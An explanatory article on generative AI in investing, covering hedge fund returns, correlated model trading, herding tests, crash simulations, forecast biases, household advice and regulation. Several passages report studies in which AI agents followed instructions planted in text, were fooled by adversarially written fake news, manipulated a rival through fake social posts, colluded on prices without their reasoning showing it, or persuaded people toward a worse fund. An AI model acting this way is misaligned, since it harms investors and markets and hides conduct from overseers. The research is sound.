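From the third quarter of 2022 to the third quarter of 2024, a hedge fund company at the 75th percentile of reliance on generative AI earned 2 to 4% a year more alpha than one at the 25th. Before then, reliance made no significant difference. Managers that don't run hedge funds gained no clear benefit. The study has since appeared in the *Review of Financial Studies*, according to Ivy College of Business' *Generative AI and Asset Management*.

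Sheng and colleagues calculated these returns by assuming that each company kept its disclosed shares for the next quarter. The calculation leaves out short positions, trades within the quarter, trading costs and fees, so these aren't the returns that the funds' investors received.

It is also hard to know whether using ChatGPT caused the difference. According to a 2025 presentation of the study, early adopters were larger, already had AI staff and had better past returns. Comparing results before and after 2022 removes any constant advantage these firms had, but not one that appeared at about the same time as ChatGPT. For example, firms with AI specialists may have bought more shares in companies that benefited from the AI boom, and the study's risk adjustments have no factor for that.

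ChatGPT's outages can help test this, because a fund can't profit from using ChatGPT while it is down. An earlier abstract by Sheng presented the outages as support for a larger effect, 3 to 5% a year. In the August 2025 version, reliance on ChatGPT helped returns significantly less in quarters with more outages on two of the four measures, but not on the two that adjust most fully for risk. Sheng and colleagues now call this weak evidence. In their survey of 45 hedge funds, only about 20% said outages had a moderate or significant effect on their work.

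In a conference discussion of the study, *Generative AI and Asset Management*, Goyal (2025) believes the central result but questions the measure of reliance. Adding variables to a regression always raises the share of variation it explains, so even a fund that had never used ChatGPT would have a positive score. For a fund with 50 holdings, 14 columns of random numbers would raise the explained share by about 0.29 on average, while the average reliance in the study was 0.26. A high score may therefore partly reflect that a fund has few holdings. Sheng and colleagues got similar results when they defined early adopters with a strict significance test, which makes it less likely that noise explains everything.

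Goyal also points out that a fund that did the opposite of what ChatGPT suggested would appear to rely on it. The same problem affects the study's later version, which reports that trades in line with ChatGPT's signals earned 2.57% a quarter, compared with 0.35% for the others. The study infers ChatGPT's recommendations from a regression fitted to each fund's own trades, so a fund that always did the opposite would still seem to agree with ChatGPT.

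Other studies measure AI use by hiring or adoption and also find higher returns. *The Impact of AI Talents on Hedge Fund Performance* links employing AI specialists to an extra 2.64% of alpha a year. For mutual funds, Zhang associates a one-standard-deviation increase in AI adoption with an extra 0.61% a year. Again, AI may not be the cause, since a firm that can attract people with AI doctorates may have other advantages.

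Sheng and colleagues' results could be consistent with the finding that AI funds have had no lead since 2017, because the two studies measured different things. Chen, Sialm and Xu compared the reported returns of funds that describe their strategies as AI-driven, while Sheng and colleagues estimated how much ordinary hedge funds used a chatbot and looked only at the shares those funds held. ChatGPT could have helped human managers choose shares even if fully automated strategies had lost their advantage.

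Any such advantage may already be shrinking. In 2022, the gap between buying and selling prices was wider for shares held by funds that relied heavily on generative AI, a sign that dealers feared trading with someone better informed. By 2024, when Sheng and colleagues estimate that about 60% of hedge funds used generative AI, the gap on days when companies reported earnings was no wider for these shares than for others.

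### What managers expect from AI

Managers who favour AI as a source of returns say that it can consider more than people can. Bridgewater argues that economics, policy and human behaviour affect markets through too many relationships for any person or team to follow. This is plausible for a macro fund, which has to connect events across dozens of countries, and AIA Macro's results are at least consistent with it.

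The doubters mostly accept that AI is useful but question whether it can find anything that competitors don't have. Dan Morillo, Citadel's former head of equity quant research, argued in 2024 that "AI gives you the consensus," whereas investors profit from differences. Chris Taylor, the London quantitative trader, attributes this to training data, which he says contains an enormous amount of bad research on trading signals and hardly any good research, because firms keep the good research secret or never write it down for others.

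That argument is weaker for a firm that gives a model its own data and research. Alentorn calls the tools very powerful but warns that they can make very big mistakes. He expects the cost of data and infrastructure to keep favouring large firms. This fits Sheng and colleagues' finding that only larger, older and more active hedge fund companies gained significantly from generative AI.

Taylor also says that AI-generated signals often improve simulated results enormously but add much less in live trading. In his experience, this happens even when researchers correct for the number of signals tested and keep future information out of the backtest.

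## What happens when many investors use the same models

Investors who use the same model can reduce one another's advantage. If enough of them rely on it, they may also affect the rest of the market, because they could all sell at once or believe the same false headline. Some trading programs may learn to compete less without being programmed to.

### How similar models could reach the same trade

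Suppose a chipmaker cuts its sales forecast and 10,000 investors ask their AI assistants what to do. The assistants run on three or four underlying models and read the same press release, and most of them recommend selling. The orders arrive within minutes and push the price down. Each assistant now sees a riskier share and a bigger loss, so it may recommend selling more. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) models a loop of this kind among wealth-management clients. Such assistants are already common. The broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts with AI trading agents by September 2026, according to Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*

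A market can normally absorb individual mistakes because one trader's error offsets another's. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested whether this works for language models. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and set aside the part of each trade that responded to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, since that part pushes the price the right way. They then measured how alike the remainders were. For N traders,

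variance of the average remainder = (1 − ρ) × σ² ÷ N + ρ × σ²

where σ² is the variance of one trader's remainder and ρ is the correlation between two traders' remainders. Adding traders shrinks the first term but not the second. A single model's variance was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010, so ρ was about 0.48. At that correlation, the remainders of a thousand models cancel out only about as well as those of two independent traders.

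More capable models behaved more alike. Two models from the same company weren't significantly more alike than two from different companies, so using several suppliers might not reduce the similarity much. But all 21 pairs came from the same seven models, so the evidence is weaker than the statistical tests suggest. The remainders also include reactions to analysts' views and recent price trends, and more capable models may react alike because they interpret this information correctly.

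### Do language models follow the crowd?

Traders can also move together by copying one another. Economists call it herding when traders ignore their own information to follow others. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2026) tested for herding among language models. They repeated a 2009 experiment in which 32 finance professionals traded an imaginary asset, but replaced the professionals with four language models.

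In one version, the asset is worth 50 unless a news event has changed its value to 0 or 100. Informed traders know that the event has happened, and each gets a private signal about its direction that is right 70% of the time. The market maker who sets the price doesn't know whether there has been any news, so the price adjusts slowly. Earlier trades contain information that the price doesn't yet reflect, so traders can profit by following them.

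| Traders | Followed their own signal | Followed the crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Finance professionals | 50.9% | 6.2% |
| Language models | 97.4% | 0% |
| Language models given guidance on maximising profit | 18.7% | 47.4% |

The models avoided herding partly by overlooking useful information. In one round, four earlier traders had bought, one had sold, and the price was 62. Using only its signal, Claude 3.7 Sonnet calculated that the asset was worth 70 if the signal was good and 30 if it was bad, so it would have bought on a good signal and sold on a bad one. With the earlier trades included, those values were 96 and 83, so buying was right either way. A fund would presumably give its trading software some guidance on maximising profit, so the last row of the table may be closer to real use than the second row.

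The models weren't perfectly logical either. When green meant good news and red meant bad, they followed their signals 98.5% of the time. When Hansen and Lee swapped the colours, the rate fell to 50.8%, and in a quarter of decisions the models would have bought on bad news and sold on good.

Liu, in a discussion of *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, notes that almost all the information available to AI is public, so it is unclear what a model's private signal would be in a real market. He also notes that the human results are old and suggests that trainers may have taught the models not to herd. The first objection matters most here. The experiment tests whether models copy other traders, but the investors in the chipmaker example sell together because their assistants read the same press release. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes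 another experiment, in which models largely copied whatever analyst rating appeared in a report, even a fake one.

### When agreement helps

If models agree because they are right, their trading should move prices to the correct level faster. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in one asset, whose true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. As language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the average gap between price and value steadily narrowed. With only language models trading, the gap averaged between $1.33 and $2.10, depending on the model. The models that traded most aggressively in response to the gap kept the price closest to the true value.

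This result supports the view that AI can make prices more informative, but the simulation made the task easier by giving every agent an estimate of the true value, which real investors have to work out for themselves. It shows that the models can act on a good estimate, but it doesn't show whether they can produce one.

AI could also make markets more liquid, meaning that people can trade large amounts without moving the price much. That requires some traders to buy while others sell. Wang and Saxena found some differences of this kind when they showed three models a falling share price with no news. Gemini 3.5 Flash bought more in up to 67% of cases when its position was new. DeepSeek V4 Flash sold in 89% of cases after a 6% fall when its position was already losing money. GPT-5.6 Luna didn't trade at all. A market with all three would have some buyers during a fall, although Gemini also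 sold in up to a third of cases when its position was losing money.

There is less evidence on liquidity than on prices. Ross and colleagues fixed the gap between buying and selling prices at 0.5%, so their simulation can't show whether AI would narrow it.

### A false headline reaches everyone

The same agreement does harm when the shared information is wrong. In a second experiment, Ross and colleagues gave every agent eight comments claiming that the estimate of the asset's value was 25 to 30% too high. When only language models traded, the average gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as with random traders. The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower figure, so the experiment partly measures how readily models follow instructions in the text they read.

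Wang and Saxena tested the models with a single headline, an unsourced report that the US markets regulator was investigating a company's accounts. Each model held 300 of the company's shares. Luna sold in 77% of cases, and DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time. They nearly always sold all 300 shares.

The models also traded on hoaxes that had fooled people. All three always sold when given a copy of the fake press release that cut the technology company Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. Gemini sold in only 28% of cases when given a false report that hackers posted from the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013, and it often identified the hoax. It sold in 96% when Wang and Saxena changed "Barack Obama" to "the President". Gemini had apparently relied on memory of the event rather than judging whether the claim was plausible, which won't help with a new hoax.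 Luna usually held its shares, commenting that the report needed confirmation.

To see what this could do to a market, Wang and Saxena simulated hundreds of agents that traded as the models had. Each agent held 300 shares priced at $100 and made a decision every four minutes. Of these agents, 14 in 15 saw the headline. In a simulation with 400 agents, if everyone who saw it sold, they would sell about 112,000 shares in four minutes, or 467 a second. Other traders in the simulation buy 80 shares a second for each dollar the price falls below its true value, so the price has to drop by about $5.80 before their buying matches the selling. If the same sales were spread over ten minutes, the price would fall by only $2.30.

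The simulated falls were often larger than this arithmetic implies, because each agent sold everything in one order and the market became harder to trade in as volatility rose. The price fell at least 5% below its true value in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92% of runs with 200, and all runs with 300 or more. The agents could also make an existing crash worse. A large sale by someone else lowered the price by 9.2% on its own, but by 17.3% when the market included 400 agents that tended to sell after falls.

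The simulated share was thinly traded, and the agents couldn't look for a second source. A few hundred of them would hardly move the share price of a company like Apple. But the controls that worked in the simulation are simple enough to be worth copying. One froze new orders after a sudden fall without waiting for the language model to respond, and another enforced loss limits outside the model. Together they removed the crashes set off by headlines and the extra selling. The trading pause that US exchanges use for large shares didn't start in any of 300 runs with headlines.

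Other experiments suggest how someone could profit from deceiving trading systems. In one that Ren and colleagues describe, software wrote fake financial news and revised it based on how a trading agent reacted. Of the fake items, 69% made it into the agent's decision-making and 26.7% changed the trade. In another, a trading program that controlled posts on a simulated social network learned to manipulate a rival that traded on sentiment, which raised the program's own profit by about 50%.

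### Programs that learn to compete less

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies programs that learn by trial and error instead of reading text. In the paper's simulated market, several programs have private information about an asset's value and place orders alongside traders without it. The more the programs buy, the more the price rises.

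The programs use a method called Q-learning. Each one keeps an estimate of how profitable every possible order is in every situation, and updates it after each round:

new estimate = old estimate + r × (profit + d × best estimate for the next round − old estimate)

where r sets how fast the program learns and d how much it values later profits. It usually places the order with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another.

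Suppose two trading programs can each buy cautiously or heavily. If both buy cautiously, the price stays low and each earns $10 a round. If only one buys heavily, it earns $12 and the other earns $5. If both buy heavily, each earns $7. In a single round, buying heavily earns more whatever the other program does, so competition should leave each with $7. Yet Dou and colleagues found that their programs kept earning more than the competitive profit, without any agreement or communication.

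Dou and colleagues identify two ways this can happen. In the first, the programs learn to treat an unusual price move as a sign that someone has traded too heavily, and respond by trading heavily themselves for a while. If that response lasts two rounds, a program that trades too heavily earns $12 in the first round and $7 in each of the next two, for a total of $26, compared with $30 for staying cautious throughout. They say this happens when there is little random trading to obscure the cause of a price move and many investors trade without regard to information about the asset's value.

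In the second way, which requires no threat of retaliation, a program tries a large order, loses money through bad luck and lowers its estimate of the profit from such orders. It then rarely tries them again, so it never learns that they are profitable on average. Errors caused by good luck don't last as long, because the program repeats an order that seemed profitable and soon corrects its estimate. Several programs can therefore all trade too cautiously, so the price reflects less of their information.

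Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling this collusion because the word implies a secret agreement and wrongdoing, and the study rules out any agreement or intent. The objection to the word is fair, but other investors would lose just as much money whatever people call it. The lack of an agreement also makes the problem harder for regulators, who would have no messages between traders to find.

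A more serious concern is that the simulation may not resemble a real market. In a conference discussion of the paper, Hao Yang (2025) describes the programs as playing an infinitely repeated game, with their behaviour measured after learning has stabilised. Q-learning usually takes a huge number of rounds to stabilise, and real firms replace their software and face new competitors long before that. The study shows that independent programs can learn to hold back, but not that any trading firm's programs have done so.

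Language models might not need to learn for as long. Ren and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 agents selling products quickly settled on prices above the competitive level. In a simulated auction, sellers colluded much more when they could message each other. Reading a model's written reasoning doesn't reliably catch this, because in another experiment the model whose reasoning best matched its behaviour still kept prices too high.

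### What the official bodies warn about

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the largest economies, is concerned about correlated markets, dependence on outside technology suppliers and cyberattacks, according to a summary in Altiorem's *The financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*. Hansen and Lee report that the International Monetary Fund's 2024 assessment lists herding among the most cited risks of generative AI in capital markets. They also cite the Bank of England's concern, in its 2025 report, that market concentration could make trading more correlated. In mid-2026 the Bank warned publicly that autonomous AI agents could trigger a market meltdown, according to Wang and Saxena.

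Ren and colleagues find that researchers have studied these risks almost entirely in simulations. Another survey, *Agentic Trading* (2026), calls crowding and simultaneous selling by AI agents plausible. The real events that researchers cite mostly involved people or older software.

| Risk | What has happened in real markets | What researchers have only simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Selling together | In the 2010 flash crash, trading algorithms helped to erase nearly $1 trillion briefly | Language-model agents nearly double the size of a crash |
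| False text | The Emulex hoax cost $2.2 billion in 16 minutes | One headline makes hundreds of agents sell at once |
| Learned collusion | No study in Ren and colleagues' survey records coordination between firms' agents in a live market | Trading programs earn more than the competitive profit |

A lack of recorded cases is only mildly reassuring, because AI agents have been trading for the public for a short time and an investigator would need records from many firms to notice agents acting together. Some firms also seem unprepared to stop a faulty system. Wang and Saxena cite a survey in which 72% of US banks had no kill switch for their AI models or no procedure for reporting failures.

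### The hedge fund losses of October 2026

Hedge funds that pick stocks lost 2.9% in the week to October 15, 2026, and lost money every day, according to Goldman Sachs figures in AsiaOne's *Global hedge funds hammered by AI selloff this week* (2026). High US inflation had led investors to expect further interest rate rises, which hurt companies that were spending heavily on AI. *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026) reports that hedge funds sold Goldman's basket of about 100 AI-related shares for five sessions in a row, mostly by closing existing holdings.

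On October 15, 2026, stock pickers, systematic funds (which trade by rules) and multi-strategy funds each lost more than 0.8%. It was the third such day that year, after none from the start of the pandemic to the end of 2025. Reuters quoted Bruno Schneller, whose firm invests in hedge funds, as saying that much of the industry had "effectively been trading the same underlying theme".

The losses are good evidence that many funds held shares in the same AI companies, but they don't show that AI tools had chosen those shares. Fund managers had other reasons to buy them, such as the long rise in their prices and their large weight in the main indices.

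The pattern of losses also suggests that what funds held mattered more than how they chose it. On October 15, systematic funds lost about 1% and stock pickers 0.9%, but among the stock pickers, technology specialists lost 2.0% and Asia specialists 2.6%. Over the whole month, Citadel's Wellington fund gained 1.7% and D.E. Shaw's Composite fund 0.7%, according to Hedgeweek's *Crowded trades trigger widespread hedge fund losses as October selloff extends* (2026). Both firms rely heavily on technology, though they also employ many human traders. Political turmoil in Brazil and France and worries about credit markets, rather than AI shares, caused some of October's losses.

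AI tools may still have added to the crowding. The chatbot in Chen and Pu's experiment favoured chipmakers and other suppliers to data centres, so anyone who followed its advice would have bought the kind of shares that hedge funds already owned.

Researchers could test whether AI tools caused crowding by comparing similar funds that relied on chatbots to different degrees, perhaps with an improved version of Sheng and colleagues' measure. If the tools did, the heavy users' holdings should have overlapped more than those of other funds, even after allowing for company size and momentum, and the heavy users should have sold on the same days. Public filings show holdings only once a quarter, so checking the timing of sales would need the daily records kept by brokers such as Goldman.

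## Deciding how far to rely on an AI forecast

Investors have to decide whether to act on a forecast before researchers settle such questions. How far to rely on it depends on how accurate the AI's past forecasts have been, who checks the new one and how much money they could lose if it is wrong. A false figure in a research note does little harm if a colleague spots it the same day. Once a fund has traded on it, the loss depends mostly on the size of the position.

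### How an overstated edge leads to too large a bet

Consider again a prediction-market contract that costs 45 cents and pays $1 if an event happens. An AI gives the event a 65% chance, but the best estimate, after giving the market price most of the weight, is 51.6%. The Kelly criterion, a standard rule for sizing bets, gives the stake that makes money grow fastest over a long series of bets:

share of money to stake = (probability − price) ÷ (1 − price)

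An investor who trusts the AI completely stakes 36% of their money on each bet, while one who uses the combined estimate stakes 12%. If the true chance of winning is 51.6%, the most likely result of 50 successive bets is 26 wins and 24 losses. The table shows what $100 would become after those bets, ignoring fees.

| Stake | After a win | After a loss | $100 after all 50 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% (trusts the AI) | +44% | −36% | $28 |
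| 12% (combined estimate) | +15% | −12% | $163 |
| 6% (half of that) | +7% | −6% | $143 |

Every contract in the table is worth more than it costs, but the investor who trusts the AI loses nearly three quarters of the money, because each pair of a 44% gain and a 36% loss turns $100 into $92.

For shares, the rule is approximately

share of money to invest = expected return above cash ÷ volatility²

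and an investor who bets k times the right amount gets

growth, as a fraction of the best possible = k × (2 − k)

Betting half the amount the formula gives keeps 75% of the growth, while betting double the formula's amount removes all of it and betting even more makes the money shrink. Betting too little is therefore much safer than betting too much, and many professionals stake half of what the formula gives, or less.

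An investor can easily overbet by this much. McLean and Pontiff found that returns from trading signals were 58% lower after publication. An investor who sized a position using the published return would bet about 2.4 times the right amount (1 ÷ 0.42), and would lose money about 90% as fast as the right bet would have made it.

One remedy is to shrink the measured edge before using it. Suppose an investor believes that the true Sharpe ratios of strategies like the one on offer are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3. The measured ratio then deserves this weight:

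weight = 0.3² ÷ (0.3² + standard error²)

An investor might start by assuming that sellers' true Sharpe ratios average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.3. A Sharpe ratio measured over one year has a standard error of about 1, so it gets a weight of 8%, and a measured ratio of 1 becomes an estimate of 0.08. With four years of data, the same measured ratio becomes 0.26. The 0.3 is a judgement, and an investor with good reason to trust a seller could choose a larger number. But most funds don't beat an index, so it is hard to justify a starting average much above zero.

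### Recent returns count for too much

The formula for shares needs an expected return and a volatility, and a language model will supply both if asked. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) tested how good these numbers are. They entered OpenAI's GPT-4o in 1,283 past contests in which people had ranked ten shares by expected return over the next week. They gave the model only the previous 12 weeks of returns, without company names.

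GPT-4o ranked shares higher if they had recently gone up, and gave the latest weeks the most weight. The human contestants did the same, but the price moves of shares in the contests tended to reverse, so both sets of forecasts were negatively related to the shares' later returns. GPT-4o extrapolated about three times as strongly as the people did on Chen and colleagues' measure, though the contestants could also use news and other information.

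In another test, researchers gave GPT-4o simulated monthly market returns. Some series tended to continue in the same direction and others tended to reverse. GPT-4o's forecasts gave the latest month a weight of 6.6 in the most persistent series and 5.9 in the one that reversed most strongly. A forecaster who learned from the data would have given it a positive weight in the first series and a negative weight in the second.

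Instructions helped only a little. With real market returns, the weight on the latest month was 9.17. It fell to 7.61 with a request for a suitable statistical model, and to 6.21 with a summary of research on this bias. Telling the model to avoid human biases in general had little effect. A user therefore has to know which bias to look for, and even then most of it remains.

Retraining the model seems to work better. In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) retrained Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. They used thousands of examples from 2001 to 2011, each pairing 12 months of a share's returns with the return that followed, and then tested the model on S&P 500 companies from 2016 to 2024.

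Before the retraining, an extra percentage point of return in the latest month raised the model's forecast by 0.39 points. Afterwards, the same extra point lowered the forecast by 0.12 points, in line with the tendency of share returns to reverse. The retraining cost a few hundred dollars. But removing a bias doesn't necessarily make a forecast profitable, and an investor could also bet on reversals with a one-line formula. People who use a commercial chatbot usually can't retrain it.

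### Too optimistic and a little too sure

Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-4o ten years of monthly returns on randomly chosen shares. They asked it for the following month's expected return and for a range with an 80% chance of containing the actual return.

| | GPT-4o | Calculated from the same past returns |
|---|---|---|
| Average expected return for the month | 2.0% | 1.38% |
| Average width of the 80% range | 21.1 points | 24.8 points |
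| Results that fell inside the range | 69% | 78% |

Actual returns averaged 1.12%. GPT-4o almost never forecast a loss, and it underestimated how often a share makes a very large gain. About 19% of results were above its range and 11% were below it.

People can do much worse than GPT-4o: in an older survey, chief financial officers' 80% ranges contained the actual result only 36% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours GPT-4o, because the executives were forecasting the whole market and the model was given the historical data. An investor who needs a range can calculate a better one in a spreadsheet.

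The two errors look modest, but they compound when an investor uses them to size a position. Compared with the historical figures, and ignoring the return on cash, GPT-4o's averages would multiply the position by

(2.0 ÷ 1.38) × (24.8 ÷ 21.1)² ≈ 2

which is enough to remove all the expected growth if the historical figures are right.

Asking the model how sure it is doesn't solve the problem. In an earlier version of the study, GPT-4o's average stated confidence in its rankings was 73%, and Chen and colleagues found no sign that adjusting for it made the forecasts more accurate. A conference abstract on the American Economic Association's website describes stated confidence as unstable and structurally biased. It finds that the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words are more reliable, but many chatbots don't show them.

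### Four chatbots and 35 Spanish shares

A chatbot with web access can use more than past returns, and a person can correct its mistakes. In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) tested how much web access and human correction help. At the start of each month from April 2025 to January 2026, they had ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity score the 35 companies in Spain's main share index. They simulated a portfolio that bought the five highest-scoring stocks and sold short the five lowest-scoring.

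The researchers questioned four chatbots in three ways. The first was a simple request, like one a casual investor might make. The second told the chatbot to combine 12 measures, such as the price-to-earnings ratio and recent momentum, using fixed weights. In the third, a person reviewed those answers and had the chatbot correct its errors. The table shows averages across the four chatbots.

| | Simple request | Detailed instructions | Instructions and human review |
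|---|---|---|---|
| Return above the index, per month | 0.35% | 2.24% | 3.04% |
| Information ratio, monthly | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Shares correctly predicted to beat or trail the index | 55.4% | 57.9% | 57.1% |
| Chatbots with a significant excess return (5% level) | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

The reviewers found many errors. One chatbot used the accounts of Amadeus Fire, a German company, instead of those of the Spanish travel technology company Amadeus. Others treated a low price relative to earnings as a bad sign, or gave every bank the same score of 0.85. One reported a weighted score of 0.71 when the correct score was 0.56. Some acknowledged an error and then kept using the wrong number. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk call this a "fluency trap", because the explanations sounded just as convincing when the numbers were wrong. They don't report how often each error occurred, but say that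 errors became less common over the ten months.

Researchers who tested four chatbots conclude that chatbots can beat the market with enough human oversight. They have fairly good evidence that careful use works better than a casual question, but weak evidence for the size of the returns. With human review, ChatGPT's excess return was 3% a month, with a 95% range from about 0% to 6%. The four chatbots also chose from the same 35 shares in the same ten months, so their results are not four independent confirmations.

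The detailed instructions also contain an investment strategy. Ordinary software could calculate the same 12 measures and apply the same weights without arithmetic errors. The study doesn't compare the chatbots with such software, so the improvement may come from the strategy rather than from the chatbots.

The benefit of human review is the least certain result. Review raised the average return but slightly lowered the share of correct predictions. Some reviews also continued after the first trading day of the month, although the simulation dated every trade from that day. The reviewers used only information from before the month began, but they could have known how the shares had started to move, which can influence the errors a person notices.

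Uploading companies' official filings helped most when the request was simple. For ChatGPT and Perplexity together, it raised the monthly excess return from about −0.1% to 1.8% for simple requests and from 1.9% to 2.7% for detailed instructions. With human review, the return fell from about 3.3% to 2.9% when filings were added. Gemini couldn't read attachments when the study began, and DeepSeek often failed to read long ones in full.

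### Do people and AI do better together?

The best-known comparison with professionals is *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (2023), by Cao, Jiang, Wang and Yang. Their machine-learning "AI analyst", trained on company disclosures, industry trends and economic data, predicted share returns better than most human analysts. The AI did best when there was a lot of clear information to process, while people did better on companies in financial distress or with many intangible assets, such as patents and brands. Combining the two improved the forecasts and removed many of the largest errors.

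Combining forecasts helps more when the forecasters make different mistakes. If two equally accurate and unbiased forecasters make unrelated errors, averaging their forecasts reduces the typical error by 29%. If the correlation between their errors is 0.9, averaging reduces the typical error by only 2.5%. Averaging also can't remove a bias that both forecasters share. For example, if an investor and GPT-4o both favour shares that have just risen, the average of their rankings will still favour those shares.

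Working with an AI can also change what a person thinks. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British research company, tested several AI designs on 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States. One significantly reduced the sunk cost bias, the tendency to stick with a poor choice because of money already spent on it. But the company's report, *How can LLMs reduce our own biases* (2025), warns that an AI can supply "a specious rationale for an unsound choice".

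An analyst can guard against this by writing down a forecast before seeing the AI's. After a hundred or so forecasts, the firm will have some evidence of whether the analyst or the AI is more accurate on each kind of company, and whether the analyst's changes to the AI's forecasts improve them. Without such a record, a firm that says a person checks every forecast can't know whether the checking helps.

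### Households that ask a chatbot

Individual investors rarely have a colleague to check an AI's answer. In a 2024 survey cited by Chen and colleagues, 35% of generative AI users said they used it to make the final decision on buying or selling a share.

The financial advice people get from AI depends a lot on what they ask for. For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), researchers asked a representative sample of people to write their own requests for advice on spending and investing, then put these to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and simulated what would happen to someone who followed the answers for life. The advice was mostly sensible. It moved people towards diversified share funds, a smaller proportion in shares as they aged, and more emergency savings. According to MIT Sloan, the answers discussed the need for easily available money 83% of the time, though only 6% of people had mentioned it.

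In *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026) asked several models for specific shares instead. The models recommended undiversified portfolios of large companies whose shares had recently risen, and chose them mainly by how much media attention they received. The portfolios earned no significant abnormal return. Together, these results suggest that a chatbot is more useful for deciding how much to save and how widely to diversify than for choosing shares.

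Even the sensible advice varied between people. Women wrote more about family, groceries and loans, and men wrote more about portfolios and cryptocurrency. Women got more cautious advice, which would leave them nearly $60,000 poorer than men by retirement, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. People new to asking AI for financial guidance would end up nearly $100,000 behind experienced users. *AI Financial Advice* randomly varied the gender label and attributed two thirds of the gender difference in investment advice to what people wrote. The other third came from the model answering the same question differently when the gender label changed.

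Those figures assume that people do what the chatbot recommends. Real households do act on such conversations in at least some settings. Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2026), in *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI*, gave some homeowners a chatbot that could help them appeal their property tax. It raised the share who filed an appeal without hiring an agent from 41.4% to 50.5%, with a smaller effect among disadvantaged households. Appealing a tax bill is less risky than investing savings, so the effect on investment could be quite different.

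A chatbot can also steer people towards a bad investment. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had participants choose between two imaginary index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by more than 20 percentage points, while one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30 points. Human advisers with a financial incentive also swayed people, but significantly less. The chatbot was just as persuasive when participants learned that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice.

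### What the law requires

In the European Union, a firm that gives personal investment advice must ask about the client's finances, knowledge and goals, and recommend only suitable investments. The EU's securities regulator, ESMA, said in May 2024 that these duties apply when a firm uses AI, and that the firm's managers are responsible for decisions whether people or software make them. The statement also covers employees who use public chatbots without their managers' approval. In March 2025, ESMA warned individual investors that public AI tools can give inaccurate or outdated answers and shouldn't be their only source of advice.

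In the United States, investment advisers must act in their clients' best interest and may not mislead clients about how they invest their money. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined two advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a combined $400,000 for false claims about AI. Delphia had advertised that its machine-learning system used its clients' data, but the SEC found that it hadn't. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Both settled without admitting or denying the findings.

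The SEC had also proposed a broader rule in July 2023. It would have required brokers and advisers that used predictive technology to deal with investors to find any conflict that put the firm's interests first and remove or neutralise it, not just disclose it. Critics in the industry objected that the rule would cover even simple tools, and the SEC withdrew it in June 2025. In the experiment by Greubel and colleagues, disclosure did not weaken the chatbot's influence, which supports the reasoning behind the proposal.

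The general duties remain, but they apply to firms that give investment advice or sell investments. A person who asks a general-purpose chatbot which shares to buy may have no such protection.

### Questions for anyone selling AI forecasts

A seller should be able to answer these questions in writing:

1. **What does the system forecast, and what is the cheapest alternative?** Ask for the results of both over the same period.

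2. **Can I see every forecast since the system went live?** The list should show when the seller made each forecast and which version of the system produced it. It should include the failures and any products the seller has closed.

3. **How many versions did you try before this one?** A seller who doesn't know can't say how much of the backtest is luck.

4. **What was left after costs, for an account of my size?** A return on $1 million may not be available on $1 billion.

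5. **How uncertain is the edge, and how did you choose the position sizes?** Ask what the positions would be if the true edge were half the estimate. If they would be half as large, the current ones may already be big enough to remove all the growth.

6. **How often did results fall inside your stated ranges?** For 80% ranges, the answer should be close to 80%, on forecasts made in advance.

7. **Who checks the output, and did their changes help?** Ask for the results with and without the human corrections.

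8. **How do you get paid?** A seller who earns a commission on what the system recommends has a reason to make it persuasive.

9. **What is the most I could lose, and who can stop the system?** Ask for the name of the person with that authority, the loss at which they would act, and the last time they tested the procedure.
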